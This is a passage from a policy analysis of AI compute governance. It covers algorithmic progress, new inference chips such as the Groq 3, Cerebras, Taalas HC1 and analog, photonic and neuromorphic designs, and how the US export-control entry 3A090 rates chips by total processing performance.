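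Researchers without many AI chips could overlook inventions that help mainly at large scale, because these may look unimpressive in small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues expect that limits on computing, including legal ones, could slow algorithmic progress substantially. If so, restricting AI chips would also slow the algorithmic progress that makes the restrictions less effective.

This works only if the rules limit research as well as finished models. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that if companies stop training stronger models but keep improving their algorithms, they will build up unused methods that others can steal. A thief would benefit from large experiments without owning the chips to run them.

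### How little computation Claude needed

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. He added that outsiders had usually overestimated the computation used and that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities. He still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

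These statements are compatible because training one model uses only a small part of a developer's computing. On the earlier assumptions, 10^26 FLOP takes about 8,000 H100-years, which a company with a million H100-equivalents could in principle complete in three days. The rest of its capacity can go to serving users, training unreleased models and running the experiments that produce better algorithms. The size of the final training run is therefore weak evidence of how much computing the developer needed to learn how to train the model.

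The figure started an argument about verification within a day. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic's count includes reinforcement learning, and called the news very bad for treaties that rely on monitoring computing. One such proposal, Plan A, would let developers publish their algorithms, assuming that governments monitor every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models need less computation than expected when Plan A was written, smaller hidden clusters become dangerous sooner.

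Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covers only most of the models and that the strongest may have used more. He supposes that Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods are three times as efficient. Reproducing it would then still take 10^26 FLOP. Both numbers are guesses, but the distinction between the strongest models and most models is important because a treaty has to cover the dangerous ones.

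Scher and Thiergart had already listed algorithmic progress in 2024 as one of the core difficulties of verification. The Claude figures make the problem more urgent for rules that apply above a fixed amount of training computation, since a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have missed most of the year's Claude models. The figures are much weaker evidence about the kind of hardware required, because a run just below that threshold would still take tens of thousands of H100s for three months, or well over 100,000 gaming cards.

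### A brain-like AI on one gaming card

The estimates so far concern improvements to roughly the present kind of AI. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, expects a different kind to replace it. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), a pair of essays, he guesses that an AI with human-level abilities could run at human speed on something like one gaming GPU, and that the same card could train it from scratch. His argument depends on four premises:

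1. The human brain does no more useful computation than a gaming card can.
2. Its abilities come from a fairly simple learning method that people could discover and program.
3. The method would run efficiently on a gaming card.
4. One card could also do the learning in a reasonable time.

The usual source for estimates of the brain's computation is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. One of his methods starts from the number of signals crossing the connections between neurons, about 10^13 to 10^15 per second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations per signal gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software.

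An RTX 5090 peaks at 2.1 × 10^14 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, within this range but below Carlsmith's 10^15. The table shows what different estimates would imply, assuming the cards always run at their peak and learning takes 30 years of human experience.

| Computation of the brain | Cards needed to run at human speed | Computation for 30 years of learning | Card-years of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
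| 10^13 FLOP/s | 1 | 10^22 FLOP | 1.4 |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 5 | 10^24 FLOP | 140 |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 480 | 10^26 FLOP | 14,000 |

Such an AI could therefore plausibly run on one card, or a handful, if the other premises hold. Training it on one card within a year or two is plausible only at the bottom of the range, unless software can learn from much less experience than a person does. Byrnes bases his guess on his own view of what the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) computes, and few others can check it.

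The policy implications are much the same if the learning takes a few hundred cards instead of one, because no export rule would stop a purchase of that size. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, 140 cards could do the learning in a year if engineers could divide the work between them. They would cost about $280,000 at the launch price. If the cards ran at 40% of their peak, the buyer would need 350 of them, which would cost about $700,000.

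Memory is a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. The brain has at least 10^14 connections between neurons. Storing one byte for each would take 100 trillion bytes, the memory of more than 3,000 RTX 5090s. Reading every byte once per second would take about 55 times the memory bandwidth of one card. A defender of the argument can reply that many connections may be redundant, and that language models small enough for a gaming card already store more facts than any person knows. This may well be right, but it relies on a guess about how much of the brain an engineer could leave out, rather than on a measurement of the brain.

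The premise about a simple learning method is the most uncertain. In its favour, the cortex has a similar structure throughout, and a region that normally handles vision can take on other work in people who are blind. People also master subjects such as quantum physics, which evolution cannot have specifically prepared them for. Critics can answer that evolution may have built a great deal into the brain that scientists don't yet understand, and that decades of research have not produced the method. That failure is weak evidence against the premise, because neural networks also failed for decades before suitable hardware made them practical.

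The history of language models supports one of Byrnes's points, that today's trends may not apply to a new design. Gundlach and colleagues found that replacing LSTMs with transformers changed how performance grows with computation. But the transformer's advantage was largest for developers with a lot of computing, and a new method might again favour them. It also might not suit a GPU, which has to fetch data from separate memory, whereas the brain stores information in the same place where it processes it.

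Even if all four premises are true, large companies could use AI chips to run thousands of copies of the same AI or train larger versions, so most frontier AI might stay in data centres. But a government or small group could reach a very dangerous level of capability without any regulated chip, so limits on AI chips would no longer prevent that. No current trend indicates how likely this is, which makes it hard to account for in a legal threshold.

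### From arithmetic to memory

Less radical changes in method have already altered which properties of a chip matter. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index, according to Radar Digital. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its reasoning model o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. The test settings differed, so small differences in score mean little. Much of the extra capability came from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason for longer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation, though with much higher running costs.

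Both methods require the model to write a lot of text, one token at a time, and in reinforcement learning it does so during training. At each step the chip reads the weights once for the whole batch, but it also reads separate working data for each conversation. With B conversations, W bytes of weights and K bytes of working data per conversation, the limit set by memory is

tokens per second = bandwidth × B ÷ (W + B × K).

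A larger batch does not reduce the working data per user (K), so the speed can never exceed bandwidth ÷ K, however fast the chip's arithmetic is. Longer reasoning increases K, which makes bandwidth more important.

Suppose a model has 25 billion weights, stored in 13.5 gigabytes, and each conversation needs 15 gigabytes of working data, which is Epoch AI's figure for a 20,000-token answer. An RTX 5090 gaming card has room for one such conversation and can produce at most about 63 tokens per second. An H100 has room for four and can produce about 180 in total. The gaming card therefore reaches about a third of the H100's output with only about a fifth of the H100's peak arithmetic speed. Developers can narrow or widen this difference, since newer designs compress the working data.

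Sparse models, such as mixtures of experts, make memory capacity more important, because the computer has to keep every weight in memory even though it uses few of them for each token. Just storing DeepSeek-V3's weights at 4 bits each takes the memory of 11 RTX 5090s or five H100s. A gaming card benefits from long reasoning if the model fits in its memory, but loses that benefit if the model is large and sparse.

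Neither change makes specialised chips unnecessary, since the best AI chips also have the fastest memory. But they do make arithmetic speed alone a worse guide to what a chip can do. A designer could keep a chip below a limit on operations per second and still give it very fast or very large memory. US export rules already take some account of memory.

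## New kinds of processor that present measures may miss

Nvidia already sells a chip, the Groq 3, that performs fewer operations per second than the H100 of 2022 but reads its memory about 45 times as fast. It entered full production in August 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production*). US export rules rate a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. The Groq 3 has a lower TPP than the H100, although Nvidia designed it to speed up its newest systems. Other new designs are hard to rate at all, because they have no fixed bit length, do no ordinary multiplication or can run only one model.

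### Models held in on-chip memory

Most AI chips keep a model's weights in separate memory chips beside the processor. The Groq 3 keeps them in static memory (SRAM) on the processor, close to the arithmetic circuits. SRAM is much faster to read but needs much more space per bit, so a chip can't hold much of it. The memory figures for the Groq 3 below come from NVIDIA, and the figure for its arithmetic speed comes from Wccftech's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin With Groq's LPX to Break Into Inference*.

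| | H100 | Groq 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit arithmetic, operations per second | 1,979 trillion | 1,200 trillion |
| TPP | 15,800 | 9,600 |
| Memory for weights | 80 gigabytes | 0.5 gigabytes |
| Memory bandwidth, bytes per second | 3.35 trillion | 150 trillion |
| Time to read the whole memory once | 24 milliseconds | 3.3 microseconds |

An H100 working on 8-bit numbers has to perform about 600 operations for each byte it reads to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. The Groq 3 needs only 8, so it is well suited to producing a reply one token at a time, which takes little arithmetic per byte. It also reads data faster than Nvidia's newer Rubin Ultra GPU, which reads 22 trillion bytes per second according to More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes*.

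The drawback is limited memory capacity. At 4 bits each, DeepSeek-V3's weights fit in five H100s but would fill 680 Groq 3s, or nearly three of Nvidia's 256-chip racks. Nvidia therefore uses the Groq 3 alongside its Rubin GPUs. The GPUs process the prompt and relate each new token to earlier ones, while the Groq chips do most of the remaining multiplication, including for the experts in a mixture-of-experts model.

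The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX on Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model with 31 billion weights. CBINEWS's *英伟达专用推理加速器Groq 3 LPX全面投产，为AI智能体提速* (2026) reports that the system produced 3,400 tokens per second with 100,000 tokens of context, four times the speed of competing platforms. The test covered running the model, not training it. The system is a commercial product, and its first customer is the cloud company Nebius.

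Cerebras, another American chipmaker, fits more memory on its chip by making the chip enormous. Its WSE-3 is 57 times the size of an H100 and holds 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory. When Cerebras opened its service to the public in August 2024, it ran Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, at 1,800 tokens per second (Willison 2024). At 16 bits per weight, the H100's memory bandwidth would limit a single user to about 210 tokens per second. Chips with large on-chip memory can also train models. In 2023 Cerebras trained a family of models with up to 13 billion weights on an earlier version of its chip. Amazon now pairs the WSE-3 with its own Trainium 3 chips, according to daily.dev.

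Regulators can easily calculate TPP for these chips, but it is a poor guide to how fast they produce text. A limit on memory capacity would not help with the Groq 3, which has less memory than a phone. A limit on memory bandwidth would help only if it counted memory on the processor as well as separate memory chips. Counting chips is no better, since an inspector would count one WSE-3 and one Groq 3 as equal.

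### One model built into the circuit

Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, builds a model's weights into a chip's circuits so that the chip doesn't have to read them from memory. Its first chip, the HC1, contains the weights of Llama 3.1 8B. In an interview for The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026), its chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, said that a single transistor can store a 4-bit weight and do the multiplication that goes with it, but he didn't reveal exactly how. The chip also has some SRAM for each conversation's working data and for small adjustments to the model. To build in a different model, Taalas changes two of the chip's more than 100 layers, which takes about two months.

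The HC1 produces about 17,000 tokens per second for one user. Taalas called this 73 times the speed of Nvidia's H200 at a tenth of the power, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). Taalas ran the tests itself, and the single-user comparison favours its chip. The implied H200 speed of about 230 tokens per second is reasonable for one user, but operators normally serve many users in a batch. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, so in theory it could produce up to 62,000 tokens per second in total. The HC1 may also be able to serve several users at once, so its total could exceed 17,000. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic acknowledges that the HC1's 3-bit and 6-bit weights make the model somewhat worse than the GPU version.

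Taalas describes the HC1 as a technology demonstrator, though developers can use it through an online service. The second generation should hold about 20 billion weights per chip, so a model the size of DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion, would need about 34 chips. Taalas has published a speed of about 12,000 tokens per second for that model, but the figure comes from a simulation, according to The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*. AMD completed its purchase of Taalas on 17 November 2026 for about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on later conditions, according to 박 (2026), in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*. Three days later, LeMagIT's *Puces IA* (2026) reported that AMD's plans for combining the technology with its other products were still unclear.

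The HC1's TPP depends on how a regulator reads the formula. A model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 billion operations per token, so generating 17,000 tokens per second takes about 270 trillion operations per second. Multiplying that by 3, the bit length of the shortest weights, gives a TPP of about 820. If the other number in each multiplication has 16 bits, and the rule uses the longer of the two, the TPP is about 4,400. Both results are far below the H100's 15,800. A chipmaker might also argue that a transistor with a fixed weight performs no multiplication, since it only selects a result.

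Even a precise rating would be a poor measure of the danger a hardwired chip poses. An HC1 can run Llama 3.1 8B and slightly adjusted versions of it, which are harmless by frontier standards at any speed. If Taalas built a model with strong hacking skills into a similar set of chips, those chips could have the same rating. Officials would have to ask which model each chip contains.

These chips also make it harder to tell AI chips from other chips in the supply chain. Recent AI chips have stood out because they use high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, but the HC1 uses neither. TSMC makes it with a 6-nanometre process, which is several generations old. Officials who tracked memory and packaging orders would miss it, although they could still ask TSMC what it was making.

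### Computing with currents and light

Digital chips represent a number as a string of bits. Analog chips represent it as a physical quantity such as an electric current. In analog in-memory computing, a grid of memory cells stores the weights, each as a conductance, which is how easily current flows through the cell. The chip applies the input numbers as voltages along the rows. By Ohm's law, each cell passes a current equal to its voltage times its conductance, and the currents in a column add up on a shared wire:

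column current = V₁G₁ + V₂G₂ + … + VₙGₙ,

where V is a voltage and G a conductance. The grid thus multiplies a row of numbers by a whole matrix in one step, without moving the weights. But the chip needs converters to turn digital numbers into voltages and currents back into digital numbers, and these use energy and space. Noise also affects the results, and the stored weights slowly drift.

Ambrogio and colleagues at IBM tested this approach in *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* (2023). They spread a speech-transcription network with 45 million weights over five chips and nearly matched the accuracy of ordinary software. The chip reached up to 12.4 trillion operations per second per watt, about four times the H100's rated 8-bit peak. However, it was a laboratory device running an already trained network, and DeepSeek-V3 has about 15,000 times as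 many weights as that network. Training on such a chip is harder because it repeatedly rewrites the cells, which is slow and wears them out.

An analog cell has no fixed bit length. Engineers can estimate an equivalent from the number of levels they can reliably distinguish, so 16 levels count as 4 bits and 256 levels as 8 bits. The estimate changes with noise, temperature and the time since the weights were written. For example, a chip might perform 1,000 trillion operations per second, with converters that handle 8-bit numbers and cells that have 16 distinguishable levels. Its TPP would be 8,000 based on the converters' bit length or 4,000 based on the cells', and a manufacturer who wants to export the chip will prefer the lower figure.

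Photonic chips do a similar calculation with light. Small modulators set the strength of light beams to represent numbers, other optical parts scale the beams by the weights, and detectors add up the light that arrives. *Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration* (2025) reports that a processor from the American company Lightmatter ran the image-recognition network ResNet, the language model BERT and a program that plays Atari games, with accuracy close to that of electronic chips on many tasks. These models have at most a few hundred million weights.

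Lightmatter rated the processor at 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, using 78 watts of electricity. An H100 is about 15 times as fast and does about 1.7 times as many 16-bit operations per watt. The processor was a prototype for running models, and Lightmatter's main business is optical links between chips.

Light passes through a photonic chip's optical parts almost instantly, so the chip's speed depends largely on the electronics that supply the inputs and read the results. A maker could speed up the chip by improving those electronics without changing the part that does the multiplication. The bit length is also debatable, because a regulator could use either the precision of the number format or that of the light measurements. Lightmatter's 16-bit format, for example, lets groups of numbers share a scale, which makes up for the limited precision of the optical calculation.

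### Brain-inspired and probabilistic chips

Different neuromorphic chips imitate different features of the brain. In a spiking chip, each artificial neuron adds up incoming signals and sends a short pulse, or spike, when the total passes a threshold. A neuron that receives a simple spike only has to add that connection's weight to its total. Neurons that don't spike cause almost no computation, so the chip saves energy when few of them are active.

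Intel's Loihi 2 is a research chip of this kind. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025), Abreu, Shrestha and colleagues adapted a 370-million-weight language model, which avoids matrix multiplication, to run on Loihi 2. In preliminary results, it produced up to three times as many tokens per second as transformer models on a small Nvidia GPU designed for devices, and used half the energy. As with SLIDE, the method for training on CPUs, the comparison changed the algorithm as well as the chip, and it covered only running the model, not training it.

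The number of operations a spiking chip performs depends on its input. A chip with a billion connections that updates 1,000 times per second does a trillion additions per second if every neuron fires at every step, but only 20 billion if 2% fire. A rule based on the theoretical maximum would overstate the chip's work 50-fold in the second case, and a rule based on typical use would need an official test. Bit length is also ambiguous, because a spike can be a single bit while the weight it triggers has 8 bits, and Loihi 2 can also send spikes that carry larger numbers.

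Regulators can learn little from the label "brain-inspired", as IBM's NorthPole shows. This research chip, which runs AI models but does not train them, places memory next to the arithmetic circuits, an arrangement inspired by the brain. But it performs ordinary multiplications on 2-, 4- or 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is easy to calculate. *Neural inference at the frontier of energy, space, and time* (Modha et al., 2023) reports that on ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, NorthPole processed 25 times as many images per unit of energy as a GPU made with similar manufacturing technology.

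Another unusual design, from the start-up Extropic, uses bits that switch at random, each influencing 16 others. Users set the strength of these influences and average many readings to get an ordinary number. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) reports over 100 times the energy efficiency of GPUs on models similar to transformers. This is the company's own claim about a recently announced chip, and the models are sparse ones designed for it. Conventional chips would still do part of the calculation.

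Random sampling makes speed and bit length depend on each other. Averaging n independent readings reduces the error by a factor of √n, so each extra bit of precision takes four times as many readings. A user who wants 5 bits instead of 4 therefore gets a quarter as many results per second, and operations per second times bit length falls by about two-thirds for the same chip.

### Chips that could run models but not train them

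If a treaty limits large training runs, inspectors have to find out what each AI chip is doing. Scher and Thiergart hope that some future chips could run models but be practically useless for training. Inspectors could then mostly leave those chips alone, and countries could keep the benefits of existing AI. This works only if the danger comes from training new models rather than running existing ones.

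Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips that can run AI models but not train them have a lead time of at least two years, plus the time needed to make enough of them to matter. They also warn that making such chips might be "extremely difficult or effectively impossible". Designing a chip for inference doesn't guarantee that it can't be used for training, and they cite a blogger who adapted Amazon's Inferentia, an inference chip, to do so. A chip would also have to withstand future training methods designed to get around its limits. They are more optimistic about domestic regulation, because companies are less able than states to hide violations and employees may report them.

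The growth of reinforcement learning makes the plan even harder, because a chip that can't update a model's weights can still generate the model's attempts at a task. In the INTELLECT-2 run, generating attempts took four-fifths of the computation, so a developer who did that work on inference-only chips would need chips that can train for only the remaining fifth. Pretraining would still need ordinary AI chips.

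Hardwired chips come closest to what Scher and Thiergart want, since nobody can retrain weights that are part of the circuit. Regulators could approve a model before the factory makes its chips. But Taalas lets users fine-tune the model by adding small sets of extra weights, called adapters. Someone could use a GPU and a copy of the same model to train an adapter, perhaps one that removes safety restrictions, and then load it onto the hardwired chip. If a model turned out to be dangerous after the chips had shipped, officials would have to recover the chips.

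### How long a new chip takes to reach the frontier

A large company can introduce a new digital chip quickly. Google designed, built and deployed its first TPU in 15 months, according to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*. That chip, which went into service in 2015, could run models but not train them. A version that could do both followed in 2017. Google had its own data centres, software and workload, so it didn't need to persuade outside customers to adopt the chip.

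Start-ups usually take longer. Groq began in 2016, and Nvidia licensed its technology nearly a decade later, in December 2025, in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion. Nvidia then announced the Groq 3 in March 2026 and had it in full production by August. The eight months from licence to full production are better evidence of how fast a dominant company can bring a mature design to market than of how long it takes to develop one.

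Etched, a start-up that makes chips only for inference, falls in between. It announced its Sohu chip for transformers in 2024 and, two years later, complete inference clusters with $1 billion in demand, according to *Etched Pulls 400+ Engineers From NVIDIA, TSMC & More* (Mujtaba, 2026). By August 2026 investors valued the company at $10.3 billion, according to *Etched lands SK Hynix investment after betting on custom AI inference chips* (Udinmwen, 2026). The demand and investment suggest interest in the chips, but don't show that frontier models run on them.

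Taalas spent about two and a half years and $30 million of its funding to produce the HC1, with about 25 employees. A government or a rival company could easily afford a similar project. The chip also needs much less software than a GPU, which removes one of the main barriers to new hardware. Scaling up would be harder, because a frontier model would need dozens of chips working together. The model might also be out of date soon after the chips arrived. The Next Platform argues that major releases are becoming less frequent, which would favour hardwired chips, but Anthropic alone released several Claude models in 2026.

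Designs that depend on unfamiliar physics or new kinds of model have developed much more slowly. DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues describe NorthPole as the result of nearly two decades of work at IBM, although it is a digital chip made with standard technology. Analog chips need memory cells that keep precise values for long periods, and photonic chips need factories that can combine optical and electronic parts reliably and in large numbers. Developers would also have to adapt frontier models to noise or sparse connections, then show that the models still work at thousands of times the size tested so far.

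Existing AI chips would still make up most of the stock for some time after a new type went on sale. Scher and Thiergart estimate that AI chips with new security features would take two to five years from the start of development to largely replace older ones. That is a reasonable guide for digital chips such as the Groq 3, though a developer could use a new type for a frontier model long before it became common. The estimate is probably too short for analog, photonic and spiking chips, because their designers still have to show that these chips can run a large model at all.

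## How United States law identifies an AI chip

The most developed legal definition of an AI chip is entry 3A090 of the United States export control list. It rates chips by peak arithmetic speed, even though many of the newest designs differ mainly in memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Department of Commerce, maintains the list. Companies need a licence to send listed chips to China and some other countries. The Bureau normally refuses licences to send the fastest data-centre chips to China.

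The Bureau introduced the entry in October 2022 and rewrote its thresholds a year later. Since then it has mostly added related rules on memory, manufacturing and cloud computing. Several of these changes came after companies had found computing power that the existing rules did not cover.

### What the entry covers

The entry in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) covers integrated circuits with "one or more digital processing units" that reach certain levels of performance. The examples include GPUs, TPUs, neural processors, in-memory processors, reprogrammable chips and chips designed for a single application. The maker's name for a chip therefore has little effect on whether the entry covers it. The examples do not include CPUs, but the main clause does not exclude them.

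The performance measure is total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second) × (bit length).

The formula includes the 2 because data sheets count a multiply-and-add as two operations. An exporter can therefore multiply the speed on the data sheet, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length. This speed must be the theoretical peak, excluding any speedup from skipping zeros in matrices. If a chip works at several precisions, its TPP is the highest of the results.

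Multiplying by bit length makes the rating largely independent of precision, since halving the bits roughly doubles a chip's speed.

The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only logic circuits made with non-planar transistors. These transistors rise above the surface of the silicon, and factories have used them since roughly the 16-nanometre generation. A designer therefore can't lower a modern chip's density by adding cheap silicon from an older process.

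| Part of the entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, but under 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but under 5.92 |

The Bureau mentions no change to these numbers in its summaries of its two 2026 rules. The density test is meant to prevent buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones, each with a TPP below 4,800. Part b is a weaker tier, in which an exporter of a data-centre chip can notify the Bureau instead of applying for a licence, and can go ahead if the Bureau doesn't object within 25 days.

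A separate part, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory sold on its own if the memory moves more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of its package. It doesn't cover memory already packaged with a processor, so it doesn't affect the rating of a finished AI chip.

Under the legal text, if the two numbers in a multiplication have different lengths, the longer one counts. This favours the higher estimate of about 4,400 for Taalas's HC1, the chip with a language model built into its circuits. That figure is between 2,400 and 4,800, so the HC1's classification would depend on its density.

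Analog chips have become harder to classify. The 2022 version of the entry had a separate formula for them, which treated every analog operation as if it used 8-bit numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) removed the formula when it simplified the calculation, after companies complained that the rules were too complex. The current text lists in-memory processors as examples but rates only digital processing units, so it is unclear how an analog grid should count.

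The European Union and the United Kingdom base their control lists largely on the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting countries. Its entry for computers descends from the supercomputer limits of the 1990s and uses "adjusted peak performance" instead of TPP. This measure counts only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits, so it is a poor guide to AI work, which mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. An H100 does at most about 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, a fifteenth of its 16-bit speed.

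### Rating an H100 and a gaming card

The H100's peak is about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The 8-bit peak of 1,979 trillion gives the same result. Dividing this TPP by the chip's area of 814 square millimetres gives a performance density of about 19. Both figures are more than three times their thresholds in part a.

Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card has a TPP of about 6,700, above 4,800. It processes 16-bit numbers at 210 trillion operations per second when it adds up the products as 32-bit numbers, and twice as fast when it adds them up as 16-bit numbers. The faster speed determines the TPP, because the legal bit length depends only on the numbers being multiplied. Using the slower speed would wrongly give a TPP of about 3,400. The card's 4-bit peak of about 1,676 trillion operations per second also gives a TPP of about 6,700.

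Nvidia made a slower version of the RTX 5090 for China, the RTX 5090 D. Nvidia advertises its speed as 2,375 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which includes the shortcut for zeros. Without the shortcut, the speed is half that, which gives a TPP of 4,750, just under the threshold.

The rules also depend on whether a chip is designed or marketed for data centres. If it is neither, the entry doesn't apply when the chip's TPP is below 4,800. If its TPP is 4,800 or more, the entry still applies, but exporters can use the notification procedure.

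| Chip | TPP | Performance density | If sold for data centres | If sold for gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 19 | Part a | Part a, with notification available |
| RTX 5090 | 6,700 | 8.9 | Part a | Part a, with notification available |
| RTX 5080 | 3,600 | 9.5 | Part a | Not listed |
| H20 | 2,370 | 2.9 | Not listed | Not listed |

The marketing test makes the biggest difference for the RTX 5080, a cheaper card that isn't on the list because it is marketed for gaming. Its TPP is above 1,600 and its density is above 5.92, so the same silicon on a card for data centres would be in the stricter tier.

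To use the notification procedure, an exporter must give the Bureau of Industry and Security the chip's TPP and performance density, and a data sheet or other evidence of what it was designed for and how it is marketed. The Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) describes chips that aren't for data centres as less sensitive and allows case-by-case review of licence applications for them. This keeps most gamers' hardware out of the licensing system, but it also means that two chips with the same arithmetic performance can have different legal status.

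The marketing test does not exempt server CPUs, because companies sell them for data centres. At its base speed, Intel's Xeon 6980P has a TPP of about 4,200. To stay out of part b, it would need a density below 1.6, which means more than 2,600 square millimetres of silicon, over three times the area of an H100. At a clock speed 15% higher, its TPP would pass 4,800 and density would no longer matter. These figures are calculated from the formula and are not a classification by Intel or the Bureau, but they suggest that ordinary server processors have reached the performance range the entry was written to cover.

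### The link-speed test of 2022

The first version of 3A090 applied to a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on a measure close to today's TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 billion bytes per second or more. The second condition was technically sound because training a large model takes many chips with fast links between them.

A chip was listed only if it reached both thresholds, so a designer could avoid the rule by keeping a chip below one of them. Nvidia's A100 reached both, with a rating of about 5,000 and links of exactly 600 billion bytes per second. For China, Nvidia made versions of its chips with slower links. The A800 had the same arithmetic speed as the A100 but links of 400 billion bytes per second. The H800 had links of 400 billion bytes per second, down from the H100's 900 billion, but its rating was still about 15,800.

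The slower links mattered less than the Bureau of Industry and Security had hoped. It later wrote that it had learned of chips outside the rule with "nearly comparable AI model training capability". DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers designed the model and its software partly to work around the slower links.

The October 2023 rule therefore dropped link speed and introduced the current combination of TPP and performance density. The Bureau also extended the licence requirement to more countries and created the notification procedure. Under the new thresholds, the A800 and the H800 both needed a licence.

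Link speed may still be worth measuring, because it separates AI chips from gaming cards better than arithmetic speed does. The mistake in 2022 was to require fast links of every listed chip. If either fast links or fast arithmetic had been enough to list a chip, the H800 would have been listed despite its slower links, but many network chips that are no use for AI arithmetic might have been listed too.

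### The H20 and memory bandwidth

Nvidia reduced the arithmetic speed of its next chip for China, the H20, instead of slowing its links. The H20 is as large as the H100, but most of its arithmetic capacity is disabled. It does about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of 2.9, just below the thresholds of 2,400 and 3.2.

Judged by its formula, the rule worked almost exactly as written, because the thresholds leave almost no room for a data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more. Such a chip has to keep its density under 1.6, so it needs more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon. Lithography machines can't print a single die much larger than about 860 square millimetres, so the designer would have to join at least two.

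But the formula leaves out memory. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of it, compared with the H100's 80, and reads it about 20% faster, at 4 trillion bytes per second. The H20 is nearly seven times slower than the H100 at training and at reading long prompts, but it can be slightly faster at producing a reply one token at a time. This strength became more valuable as developers began to use more computing power for long reasoning and reinforcement learning.

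In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any other chip with similar memory or link bandwidth. The government did not change the thresholds in 3A090. In July Nvidia said the government had promised to grant the licences.

Memory bandwidth entered the published rules in January 2026 as a criterion for reviewing licence applications, but it is not part of the definition. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy on some listed chips for China and Macau. If a chip has a TPP under 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second, the Bureau now reviews applications case by case instead of presuming refusal.

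The rule names two chips that qualify, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, and its limits are close to their specifications. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit, and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a memory bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per second.

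Applicants must also meet conditions unrelated to how the chip works. For example, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from every shipment to confirm the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, link bandwidth and memory capacity. This testing addresses a weakness of the definition, which otherwise relies on the manufacturer's own figures.

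The bandwidth limit only affects how the Bureau treats chips already on the list. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 and a density of 3 would be outside 3A090, however fast its memory. A chip that combines little arithmetic with fast memory, as the H20 does, can therefore still fall outside the definition, and the government would need another letter or a new rule to restrict it.

The memory bandwidth limit also applies only to DRAM. In the text reproduced by GOMSA (2026), a customs broker, total DRAM bandwidth covers high-bandwidth memory and the graphics memory used on gaming cards. It excludes memory on the processor itself, such as the SRAM in Nvidia's Groq 3. With a TPP of about 9,600, the Groq 3 appears to be within both technical limits, even though it reads its memory about 19 times as fast as the B200.

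The relaxed policy instead excludes the Groq 3 because of timing. It covers only chips that were commercially available in the United States when the Bureau published the rule on 15 January 2026, and Nvidia announced the Groq 3 in March. A cut-off date protects against designs nobody foresaw, but officials would have to keep updating it for the policy to stay useful to exporters.

### Identifying chips at the factory

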